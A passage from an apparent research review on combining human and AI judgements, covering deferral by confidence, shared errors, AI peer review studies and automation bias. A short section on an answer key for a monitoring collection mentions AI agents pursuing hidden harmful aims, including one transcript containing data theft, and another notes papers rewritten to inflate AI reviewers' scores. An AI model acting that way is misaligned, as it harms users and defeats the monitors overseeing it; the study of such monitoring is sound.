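The tuned rules sent people only 9 of the 85 items where handing over the decision would have helped. The model's confidence was lowest on items that neither it nor people got right, where handing over gains nothing. Raising the confidence cut-off to reach more of the 85 would also send people some items that only the model had right. Even the best possible cut-off, chosen using the test answers, would have gained only 0.6 points.

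When Sonnet was unsure, whether it or the panels were more often right also varied by task. Shi and colleagues looked at items where no more than three of Sonnet's five answers agreed. When Sonnet and the panels disagreed on these items, the panels were right 33 times and Sonnet 17 times on the cultural questions. On the puzzles, Sonnet was right 17 times and the panels 11.

Sometimes the machine was wrong with full confidence. On unsafe robot tasks, the rule that compares confidence missed 39 correct refusals by the panels because all five of Sonnet's answers agreed. In Xu and colleagues' three deception collections, confidence was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers often rescale confidence so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. This makes confidence more accurate on average, but it can't separate right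 answers from wrong ones that started with the same confidence.

Models' confidence does not expose the errors they share. On 46 difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and two of three Claude models chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would explain, and that the models tended to be confident in these shared errors.

A selector could instead use the type of question. Xu and colleagues read the disagreements in their data and found some plausible patterns. For example, people did better on facts that needed a single search, and the model did better on facts that needed several. People noticed when an AI was coaxing a user into finding a researcher's email address, while the model detected suspicious links.

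Shi and colleagues turned these patterns into instructions for GPT-5.4-mini, which read each new question and decided whether a panel or the model should answer it. Averaged over the eight collections, the result was 1.1 points below the model alone, a difference that chance could explain. The instructions helped on deceptive messages (up 4.6 points) and hurt on cultural questions (down 6.9). Adding worked examples to the instructions switched 20 of 54 logic puzzles from one judge to the other. Patterns found in one set of disagreements may not hold in the next, and those about robots, insider trading and cultural questions have not yet been shown to hold in a new set.

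### Do better models leave less for people to correct?

The share of items that only people get right cannot exceed the machine's error rate, so it must shrink as a model approaches perfect accuracy. For a mixed team, the important question is whether people can still correct the same fraction of the machine's remaining errors.

Shi and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison between Sonnet and a weaker model, Qwen 3.5 9B, using the same panels' answers. Without the web-search questions, on which Qwen scored only 7.9%, the panels were right where Qwen was wrong on about 18% of items, and right where Sonnet was wrong on about 12%. Those items make up about 42% of Qwen's errors and 36% of Sonnet's. So most of the decline came from Sonnet making fewer errors, and a little from its remaining errors being harder for people. The comparison involves only two models, and Sonnet's ability to search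 the web on cultural questions may explain part of the difference.

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of models, giving 960 two-choice questions about images to 20 models and to groups of about six people. When people read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked, they correctly answered 353 items (37%) that the weakest model got wrong, and 28 (3%) that Gemini 3.8 Flash got wrong. The number of items that only the model got right varied much less, from 32 to 71.

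The strongest models also tended to miss different questions from one another. Of 518 questions that people answered correctly, only two were missed by nine or more of the eleven strong models, so another model could probably have corrected many of the errors that people could. On the text tasks, however, Gemini corrected fewer of Sonnet's errors than the panels did.

But what counts as a human error depends on how people have to work. Thirteen of the 20 models beat people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, but only six beat people who read the question first and took their time. Most of the items that the strong models got right and people got wrong came from three collections of large pictures with small details. The participants could not zoom in, and some of those details may have been impossible to see on their screens.

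Even questions chosen because machines fail them can quickly become easier for machines than for a single person. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote simple questions in May and June 2026 and kept those on which at least one leading model failed in four attempts. By November, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, compared with 90.8% for individual people on the original versions. A panel of people could still have corrected every remaining model error on those originals, but only because the researchers had dropped any question that fewer than three of four people solved. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers.

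As models become more accurate, their remaining errors may also become more like people's, just as they become more like other models' errors. In the image study, the more accurate models' errors overlapped with people's more than accuracy alone would predict, most clearly for people who took their time. In theory, once a machine is strong enough, a person can no longer improve on it, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* shows that this happens sooner when the person and the machine share more information.

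The figures from the two main studies, 8.9% and 12.7%, can't be used to infer a trend, because the studies used different items, people and models. Shi and colleagues also looked for tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%. They most often rejected a task because the model already did too well on it, scoring about 96% on two of the rejected tests. The 12.7% therefore applies to tasks on which models still perform poorly. If later researchers apply the same rule to newer models, they will again find tasks with room for people to help, even if such tasks have become rare in ordinary work.

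For a convincing test, researchers would choose items from real work without regard to how well machines do on them, keep the human answers fixed and run each new model on the same items. They would then report, of the items each model got wrong, the fraction that people got right. They would also need to recheck the answer key.

Both studies used a collection that asks whether an AI agent behaved suspiciously while doing a task, but the answer key seems to record whether the agent succeeded in its hidden harmful aim. An agent that tried and failed can therefore count as innocent, and a judge who noticed nothing is marked correct. Shi and colleagues found a transcript in which assisted raters had supposedly been misled into calling an agent suspicious, but the transcript did contain the data theft the model had described. In Xu and colleagues' study, this collection had the largest human-only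 share, 21.9% of 64 items.

### Would experts overlap less?

Both studies used crowd workers. Some had experience evaluating AI systems, but few probably knew much organic chemistry. Experts should be right more often, and if their errors overlapped with the machine's to the same degree, the human-only share would rise. It might not rise by much if specialists also get wrong the questions that a strong model gets wrong.

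The crowd workers' results on specialist questions are a poor guide to what experts would add. In Xu and colleagues' data, only the crowd workers were right on 9 of the 88 graduate-level science questions (10.2%). But the first option was always correct on these questions because of a mistake in preparing them. The workers chose it 38% of the time, compared with 21% on other multiple-choice questions, so some of the nine correct answers may have come from a preference for the first option.

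*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* compares 48 experts with specially trained models on 89 research pitches. The experts' majority verdict and the models were both wrong on 20 pitches. About 19 would be expected if their errors were independent, so the correlation (phi) is about 0.03. With so few pitches, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.2, but even the top of that range is well below the 0.41 for crowd workers.

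Yet the experts could correct only 13 of the models' errors (39%), hardly more than the share of Sonnet's errors that the crowd workers could correct (37%). The experts' errors were more independent, but the experts were right less than half the time. Judging the promise of a research idea is also very different from spotting an unsafe instruction to a robot. To separate the effect of expertise from that of the task, researchers would need experts, crowd workers and the same model to judge the same items.

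## What do human and machine reviewers of scientific papers each miss?

In peer review, researchers from the same field read a paper before publication, list its faults and advise the editor on whether to accept it. Some journals and conferences now also get reviews from LLMs, so specialists and machines have judged many of the same papers. Their verdicts are hard to check because there is no established correct verdict to compare them with, and reviewers often disagree. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, and each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The faults that reviewers list are more useful evidence because other experts can check each one.

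### Forty-five scientists check 2,960 criticisms

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had experts do this for 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They chose papers whose referee reports and original manuscripts are public, so that three AI reviewers could read the same version as the human referees. The AI reviewers could also open supplementary files, inspect the papers' code and search the web, except for the publishers' sites. Each AI reviewer could make up to five criticisms per paper.

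The 45 scientists worked in the papers' subfields and spent 469 hours on the ratings. They judged whether each criticism was correct, how significant it was and whether it came with enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human review of each paper. The table's last column shows the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance of correct criticisms (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Good on all three |
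|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The models made more mistakes than the best referee, but their correct criticisms were more important on average. In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best referee is too large to attribute to chance.

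The format probably helped the models. A reviewer limited to five points will leave out the typos and small suggestions that referees often add, and the prompt told the models to support every point with quotations. Kim and colleagues treat the limit as a handicap for the models, and they are right if one counts useful points. By their count, the best human review contained about five criticisms that were good on all three measures, and GPT-5.2's contained about 2.4. An author would learn more from the human review but would also have to read more minor remarks.

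The ratings are also noisy, so small differences between the rows mean little. Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms and agreed on whether they were correct 85.8% of the time, but because most criticisms were correct, they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. They agreed on which of three levels of significance a criticism had 59.9% of the time.

### Faults that only one side found

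Kim and colleagues then used GPT-5.4 to identify matching criticisms, meaning the same complaint about the same part of the paper. They corrected the totals for the model's error rate on 164 pairs that people had labelled.

About 26% of the models' criticisms had no match in any human review. The scientists rated 81.8% of these correct, about the same as for the models' other criticisms, but they were somewhat less likely to be highly significant (57.6% compared with 63.5%).

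Together, the three models missed 53.7% of the criticisms that human reviewers raised, and about 41% of the human criticisms that were good on all three measures. This is partly because each model could make at most five criticisms, or 15 in total, while a typical set of human reviews contained about 25.

A longer list may not help much, though. Kim and colleagues built a benchmark from the same study, with an AI doing the rating. On this benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 raised 39% of the strongest human criticisms when it could make five points. Another reviewing service that used the same model made nearly 19 points per paper but raised only 41%.

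In their written comments, the scientists most often praised the models' detailed technical knowledge and their ability to check statistics and methods, read the authors' code and find contradictions between sections. In a paper on neural networks for quantum physics, GPT-5.2 found that the equation in the text and the published algorithm seemed to describe different calculations. No other reviewer had checked this. The scientist who rated the criticism was impressed, and admitted to rarely reading code because it takes so long.

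Experts most often complained that the models didn't know what a field considers normal. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out details that an outsider would need to reproduce the analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing, but explained that the physicists at CERN keep such information internally and nobody expects them to publish it. The models were also often too harsh about minor issues.

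Another 37 comments by models wrongly described information as missing from the paper. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air pollution ignored a known bias in climate models, but the paper had an equation and several lines of text about correcting that bias. Kim and colleagues suspect that models lose such details when they have to summarise long files to save space.

### How alike are AI reviews?

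Two criticisms of the same paper, each from a different reviewer, were the same 20.9% of the time when the reviewers were different models and 3.4% of the time when they were different people.

These percentages exaggerate the difference, because the models wrote shorter lists. Suppose two people each make nine criticisms and share three of them. That gives 3 matches among 81 pairs, or 3.7%. If two models each make four criticisms and also share three, they have 3 matches among 16 pairs, or 19%. The second figure is five times the first, but the models share three-quarters of their points and the people share a third, so the models' proportion is only a little over twice as high. If we allow for the average length of the real reviews, the difference is still large, but the models overlapped roughly three times as much as people did, not six times.

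An AI reviewer and a human reviewer made the same criticism in 5.1% of pairs, close to the figure for two human reviewers. One AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points in a human review, about as many as a second human reviewer did (25.8%).

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found the same tendency at ICLR 2026, another AI conference. A detection program had labelled 21% of its 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated. Baumann and colleagues converted each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording, then measured how similar the lists were, with identical texts scoring 1. Reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486 if AI had written them and 0.467 otherwise.

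That difference is small, but it was larger when the researchers generated their own AI reviews of 60 of the papers. AI reviews of the same paper had a similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for the conference's human reviews. Across different papers, the similarity was 0.646 for GPT-5.1 and 0.470 for people. Some of this similarity is only shared style. GPT-5.1 used "if not, can you comment on" in reviews of 13.3% of the papers, while the most common human phrases appeared in fewer than 1%. However, the gap grew when the researchers compared only the weaknesses and questions, so it doesn't come just from stock phrases in the summaries.

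The models' scores were also more alike, correlating with one another at 0.49 but with human scores at only 0.15. Human scores were better than AI scores at predicting which papers the conference accepted, with an area under the curve of 0.822 against 0.710. This is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems, because the people who made the decisions had seen the scores, and the human average for a paper usually included more scores, since most reviews were human.

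### An AI review for every paper at a conference

In the largest trial so far, the AAAI-26 conference added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. The system, described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026), examined each paper in five stages: story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code and search the literature. It then wrote a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

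The organisers asked authors and committee members to rate their agreement with nine statements about the reviews, on a scale from −2 to 2, and received 5,834 responses. The AI reviews did better on six of the statements, with the largest lead for finding technical errors.

| Statement about the review | AI average minus human average |
|---|---|
| Identifies technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raises points not considered before | +0.61 |
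| Suggests better presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggests better research design | +0.49 |
| Is thorough | +0.48 |
| Overemphasises minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Contains technical errors | 0.22 worse |
| Makes wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

In written comments, people complained most often that the AI reviewers judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. They also complained about nitpicking, excessive length, misread equations and tables, and a shallow grasp of the field.

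Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said that it changed their evaluation of the paper.

The authors' preference for AI reviews is weaker evidence than the preference of readers who did not know whether a person or an AI had written each review. Authors submitted only 575 ratings of AI reviews, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. The AI reviews also gave no score or recommendation, so authors had less reason to resent them than a human review that contributed to their paper's rejection.

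### Planted errors

Nobody has a complete list of the errors in a real paper, but researchers can plant errors in one and count how many the reviewers find. In a 2008 experiment, 607 human reviewers assessed reports of clinical trials without knowing that they contained deliberate mistakes, such as a flawed procedure for assigning patients at random. The reviewers found about 27% of the mistakes. Individual reviewers can do much worse. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites a test in which nearly a quarter of reviewers found at most one of nine planted errors.

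In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted a study on the preprint server medRxiv that gave such manuscripts to 15 LLMs. According to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, the weakest model found 53% of the errors and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96%. If three people each found 27% of the errors and their misses were independent, they would together find 61%.

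The models could have seen the older manuscripts during training, so the team added trials published in 2026 with the same 14 types of error. Opus 5.5 found 99% of the errors in these trials. Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, a Russian news report, adds that two other Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, judged which errors each review had caught. They might have favoured another Claude model, but a fixed answer key left them little room to do so.

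A more serious problem is that the detection rate ignores false alarms, so a low threshold for reporting errors could inflate it. But this probably doesn't explain a gap as wide as 27% to 96%, especially since the models in Kim's study were mostly correct when limited to five criticisms.

The planted errors were also easy for a machine to check for. Every trial report should explain how patients were assigned to groups, so a reviewer can look for this without knowing much about the disease. Biswas and colleagues planted a wider range of errors in 783 altered versions of conference papers. Their system caught 76% of errors in correctness and 75% of those in experiments, but only 45% of those concerning a paper's significance. The model had found 53% in the stage devoted to significance, so some were missing from the final review. No people took this test, but authors and committee members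 had complained about the same weakness. *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026) likewise found that models' ability to detect errors varied with the type of error and the section of the paper.

### Better than excellent human reviews?

King and Worthington (2026) make the strongest claim for AI reviewers in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They used 134 reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen experts to help authors improve papers before submitting them to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the same 124 papers, once with the instructions given to the experts and once with a special prompt and web search.

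GPT-5.5 compared each pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if the model picked it both times. The AI reviews won by wide margins in every area, including theory, methods and writing. The share of their claims that were incorrect was also about a third of the share in the human reviews. Three former journal editors, who didn't know which reviews were human, each judged ten of the pairs and mostly preferred the AI reviews too.

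Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that an AI judge may favour reviews by another AI because the two think alike. King and Worthington had anticipated this, so they used a judge from a different company and also tested the effect of rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. Choosing a judge from a different company only partly guards against this bias, but an AI judge's bias cannot explain the editors' verdicts.

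Li's second objection is that the editors couldn't judge the scientific depth of the reviews because they hadn't read the papers as closely as an author or referee would. A false criticism can look as good as a true one to someone who hasn't read the paper. King and Worthington did check the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they also gave GPT-5.5 the full papers in a later test, and that it preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. That answers the objection for the AI judge but not for the editors, and the papers' own authors, who knew them best, never compared the two reviews.

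The finding about incorrect claims also conflicts with Kim's study, in which specialists found more mistakes in the AI reviews than in the best human ones. Opus 4.8 is newer than the models in that study, which may explain part of the difference. But specialists can better recognize when a criticism ignores the customs of their field, so their judgment of that kind of mistake deserves more weight.

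Other comparisons disagree as well:

- For 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT, according to King and Worthington's summary.
- Li cites a study by Lemberger and others in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness.
- Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, compared AI reviews of 40 cardiology manuscripts with 77 human ones. Two editors who did not know the source rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.
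- Interim results from BMJ journals, presented at the Peer Review Congress, gave LLM reviews 4.00 for constructiveness and human reviews 3.00.

Li concludes that authors and reviewers generally answer "no", but this gives too little weight to AAAI-26, where both groups took part and the AI reviews did better on most criteria. The studies may disagree because they measured different things. AI reviews tend to do better when judges rate how thorough, clear or constructive a single review is. The *BMJ Open* study also looked at how varied the points were, and people did better on that measure.

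Journals usually require authors to answer every point a reviewer raises. Li has seen an AI raise more than 30 points on one paper, and worries that an author who had to answer them all could spend weeks on trivia. Authors at AAAI-26 did not have to answer the AI review, and nobody has yet tested AI reviews where authors must answer every point.

### Replacing three referees with three models

AI reviewers are better at finding faults that take patient checking, such as a wrong statistical test, a contradiction between two sections, or code that doesn't do what the paper claims. Human specialists are better at judging whether the work is new, whether it matters, and whether an apparent gap is normal in the field. A single AI review therefore adds a lot to a set of human ones.

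A second and third AI review add less. In Kim's study, one model raised 26.9% of the human criticisms. If three models had noticed different things independently, they would have raised

1 − (1 − 0.269)³ ≈ 0.61

or 61% of them. They actually raised 46.3%. Some of this shortfall would occur with three people as well, because some faults are easier to notice than others. But the three models looked at most of the right places, commenting on the same parts of the paper as 83% of the human criticisms. Authors would still hear about their methods section or their second figure, but often not about what the human referees thought was wrong with it.

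Disagreement among human referees also helps an editor spot unreasonable demands. If one referee demands data that nobody in the field publishes, the other two probably won't, and the editor can discount the demand. Three models may all make the same demand, and the editor could mistake their agreement for confirmation.

Authors could also exploit the similarity, because a rewrite that raises one model's score may well raise the other two models' scores. Baumann and colleagues had an LLM rewrite papers using their first AI reviews, without improving the science, and the AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average.

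## What happens to a person's errors once the machine's answer is visible?

Many reviewers see the machine's answer before they give their own. For example, a teacher may see a suggested mark beside an essay, or a doctor may listen to a recording that the machine has already labelled "abnormal". Automation bias occurs when a person follows a machine's wrong output even though their own judgement or other evidence would have corrected it, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign.

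Automation bias turns separate errors into shared ones. In the example of 100 invented items, the person scores 70 and the machine 80, with 10 items that only the person gets right and 20 that only the machine gets right. Suppose the person sees the machine's answers and adopts them in half of these disagreements. The person gains 10 correct answers and loses 5, and so rises from 70 to 75. But both are now wrong on 15 items instead of 10, and the oracle accuracy falls from 90 to 85. The person has become more accurate but less useful as a check on the machine. The crowd workers who saw Claude Sonnet's suggested answers lost their independence in much the same way, but did not become more accurate overall.

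People's judgements shift toward the machine's answer partly because it acts as an anchor. Accepting the answer also saves effort, and Jain and colleagues note that relying too much on a machine is often a rational trade-off. If the machine is right 19 times in 20 and a proper check takes ten minutes, even a reviewer who catches every error needs an average of more than three hours to find each one. When the reviewer does check and reaches the same answer, the agreement feels like confirmation, but it adds little unless the two relied on different evidence.

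### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect means treating two sources as independent when they partly rest on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* calculates the harm this does. In its model, the person and the machine each average some clues from a common pool, and the person then combines the two estimates. The person knows how accurate each estimate is, but wrongly believes that the estimates share no clues.

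Suppose someone is valuing a flat. They know what such flats usually cost and have viewed this one. The machine has the notes from the viewing and also the price of a recent sale next door. These three pieces of information are equally reliable, with independent errors whose average square is 1. Averaging the usual price and the viewing gives the person an expected squared error of

(1/2)² + (1/2)² = 0.50

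The machine reports the average of the viewing and the sale. Anyone who correctly combines this average with the usual price gives each of the three a weight of one-third. The error is then 3 × (1/3)², or 0.33, which is the score for the machine alone.

The person sees that the report rests on two clues and gives it twice the weight of their own viewing. The usual price gets a quarter, the viewing a quarter and the report a half. But half of the report is the viewing again, so the viewing really gets a half and the sale only a quarter:

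(1/2)² + (1/4)² + (1/4)² = 0.375

The advice has improved the person's estimate, but it is still worse than the machine's.

The general formula is

expected squared error = 1/T + 2λa/T²

where a is the machine's precision (1 divided by its squared error), λ is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has, and T is the sum of the precisions of the prior knowledge, the person and the machine. In the example, T is 4, λ is 0.5 and a is 2. The second term is the penalty for overlap. The table applies the formula to two other machines as well.

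| What the machine knows | Person alone | Machine alone | Person with advice | Best use of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person's own clue | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| As much as the person, half of it shared | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| The person's clue and one more | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

In the top row, the machine's answer only repeats what the person already knows. The person takes it as confirmation and does worse than with no advice. In the middle row, the person does better with the advice than either the person or the machine could alone.

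When the machine shares half of its clues with the person, as in the lower two rows, the machine alone does best once its precision exceeds about 1.4 times the person's. This assumes that people never learn to allow for the overlap. The paper suggests training them to do so or designing displays that separate new information from old.

Professionals seem to make mistakes when they combine an AI's predictions with their own information. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as if they were independent of their own information. On average, the predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate, but additional information about the patient did.

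### Forty-eight physicians and a failing machine

In the flat example, the person knows how good the machine is, but real reviewers usually know only how good it was when somebody last tested it. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues ran a randomised trial to examine what happens when that knowledge goes out of date. They published it as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026.

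Forty-eight physicians classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but had actually set its answers by hand. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. The physicians' accuracy fell from 81.5% on the first ten recordings to 58.3% on the last ten.

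In the first block, the physicians did worse than the machine they were supervising. In the other three, they did better than the machine, so they must have caught some of its errors, but worse than physicians who judged the same recordings without advice. The machine's advice was therefore already harmful when it was right 60% of the time.

Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 physicians mentioned the decline in the machine's accuracy unprompted, and 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly. The early decline was hard to spot. A physician who is right 80% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the machine's, would disagree with it on about three of the first ten recordings, four of the next ten and five of the third ten. But in the last block, they would disagree on eight out of ten. The average trust rating still fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale.

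Half of the physicians had to answer before they saw the machine's answer, and could then revise their own. In the last block, their final answers were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for physicians who saw the machine's answer first. With 24 people in each group, the 95% interval for that gap is about −2 to 27 points, so answering first may not have done any harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

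Before the physicians saw the machine's verdict, their accuracy did not fall significantly over the four blocks, even though in the last block the picture of each sound came from a different recording. When they heard the same recording again with the verdict, they gave up some of their correct answers. Every verdict in that block was wrong, so it differed from a physician's first answer only when that answer was right.

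The physicians' confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the machine. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led people to doubt themselves instead of the machine.

Eighteen of the 48 "physicians" were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors, although experience made no difference to the results. A machine that goes from 90% to 0% within 40 cases is also unusual. Real faults may be subtler, and doctors in a clinic have less time to notice them but know more about the patient. DHInsights reports a similar finding from a July 2026 study in *PLOS Digital Health*, in which doctors judged a treatment for a fictitious disease. They tended to follow an AI's classification of the patients even when the results in front of them contradicted it.

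### Does answering first help?

Asking people to answer before they see the machine's advice became a standard remedy after *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos. It tested cognitive forcing, their term for making people think about a case before they can accept advice. Jain and colleagues cite it as evidence that requiring an initial decision can reduce over-reliance. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend that people who supervise AI agents answer first, because this prevents anchoring and records what they thought.

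Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before making their own judgement. Physicians deferred most when an LLM's explanation came first.

The heart-sound trial may have turned out differently because its participants were unsure of themselves. They rated their skill at listening to hearts at 3 out of 5 on average, and only one in six had worked with digital recordings before. Writing down a guess first may not have made them more willing to keep it when a machine that was supposedly 96% accurate disagreed. If this explanation is right, answering first should help most where people have good reason to trust their own judgement. A trial could test this by giving the same task to groups with different levels of skill.

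Answering before seeing the machine's answer gives people an independent first judgement, even if it does not protect their final one. In the heart-sound trial, a hospital that had kept the physicians' first answers would still have had judgements unaffected by the machine's failure. It could also have counted how often those answers differed from the machine's, and a rise from three disagreements in ten cases to eight in ten would have exposed the fault. Answering first takes longer because people judge each case twice, and Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

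### When the label says "AI"

People may also respond to the mere belief that advice comes from a machine. To isolate this effect, researchers present the same advice under different labels. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) used this method with 1,339 teachers in Greece.

Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI. The exercise had five answers, and a list showed which were correct. The fair mark was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where one was correct. Each teacher then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the 5 would be off by 3 points.

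| Suggested mark | Average error, "colleague" | Average error, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague. Goulas and colleagues report that the error was 22% larger, based on the adjusted difference of 0.30 points; the raw difference of 0.20 points is about 14%. Either way, the label mattered much less than the suggestion itself. Even when teachers thought the mark came from a colleague, they were off by 1.4 points on average, although they could work out the fair mark from the list.

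In the lenient version, teachers came slightly closer to the fair mark with the AI label, but the interval includes sizeable effects in both directions. This is only a faint hint of the over-correction one might expect if teachers distrusted the machine.

According to the paper, teachers let harsh marks stand because they saw the AI as competent and responsible. This is hard to reconcile with the teachers' ratings, since they rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions. They also gave these ratings after marking the exercise, so they may have been justifying what they had just done.

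The opposite failure, giving a machine too little weight, appears more clearly among doctors. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) gave 372 Danish family doctors invented cases of possible urinary tract infection. The doctors estimated the chance of infection in each case before and after seeing a test result from either an AI or a dipstick, the usual quick urine test. The two were equally accurate, but doctors changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI. If a dipstick result raised a doctor's estimate from 40% to 60%, the same result from the AI would raise it only to about 52%.

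About a third of the doctors largely ignored the AI. Those who used it wrongly treated positive and negative results as equally informative. When they saw the AI's result along with another that added nothing new, they counted the same evidence twice. These mistakes led doctors to prescribe more antibiotics when they had the AI's result.

Giving a machine's report less weight can partly make up for counting the same evidence twice. In the example of the flat, a 41% discount reduces the person's error from 0.56 to 0.53 if the report contains only information the person already has. But if the report also takes into account the sale next door, the same discount raises the error from 0.375 to 0.383. Telling people to trust a machine less, or more, is therefore poor advice unless they also know what it adds to their own information.

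People can also fail to benefit from a machine that is right. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasound scans, half from patients with a severely narrowed aortic valve. The AI identified all 100 severe cases, yet the cardiologists did not diagnose the condition more often with its help. They did agree with one another more, work faster and refer more patients for further tests. A hospital that judged the system by agreement between its doctors might have thought their diagnoses had improved.

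The doctors in Denmark trusted an AI less than a familiar test, while the Greek teachers corrected an AI's harsh marks less than a colleague's. Whether people trust a machine too much or too little depends on what it replaces and, at least for the teachers, on the direction of its error, so neither result supports a general rule.

### Evidence without a verdict

A reviewer can't tell from a verdict what evidence it rests on, so they can't see how much of that evidence is new to them. Jain and colleagues tried leaving the verdict out. Their raters checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Nine groups of raters each saw a different version of this material, and a tenth group worked without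 it. Each group had about 72 people.

The main comparison covered the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. It was right on only 60.5% of these, so copying it would produce many errors. Raters who saw its reasoning, evidence and verdict were right 86% of the time when the fact-checker was right, compared with 71.3% for raters working alone. But when the fact-checker was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters working alone.

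Raters who saw only the search results and selected quotations gained less from the machine's help, but its errors did not make them less accurate. They were right 79.3% of the time when the machine was right. When it was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for raters working alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The machine may often have found a useful source but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. If so, hiding the conclusion still leaves the rater with the useful source.

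Giving raters less guidance than this made no clear difference, whether they saw search results without selected quotations or a debate in which the machine argued for both verdicts. Raters may have ignored the debate because it contained twice as much text as any other version.

Only the version that showed evidence alone significantly improved accuracy across all 280 sentences (p = 0.023). With nine versions to compare, there was roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one would do this well by luck. It is more certain that verdicts mislead people when the machine is wrong, because this happened in several versions that combined a verdict with reasons or a confidence score.

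In a follow-up with more raters, panels that could see the evidence judged the 280 hard sentences, and the machine judged the rest. Together they were right on 91.3% of all sentences, compared with 89.3% when the panels worked without help. Practice may explain some of this gain, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again.

Raters improved with practice. In a third round, individual raters working alone were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Seeing the machine's evidence no longer made them more accurate on the hard sentences, and seeing everything, including the verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate. As reviewers become more skilled, the machine's research can help them less and its mistakes can harm their accuracy more. A team that starts by showing evidence should therefore test again whether it still helps once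 its reviewers have gained experience.

### Approval fatigue and loss of skill

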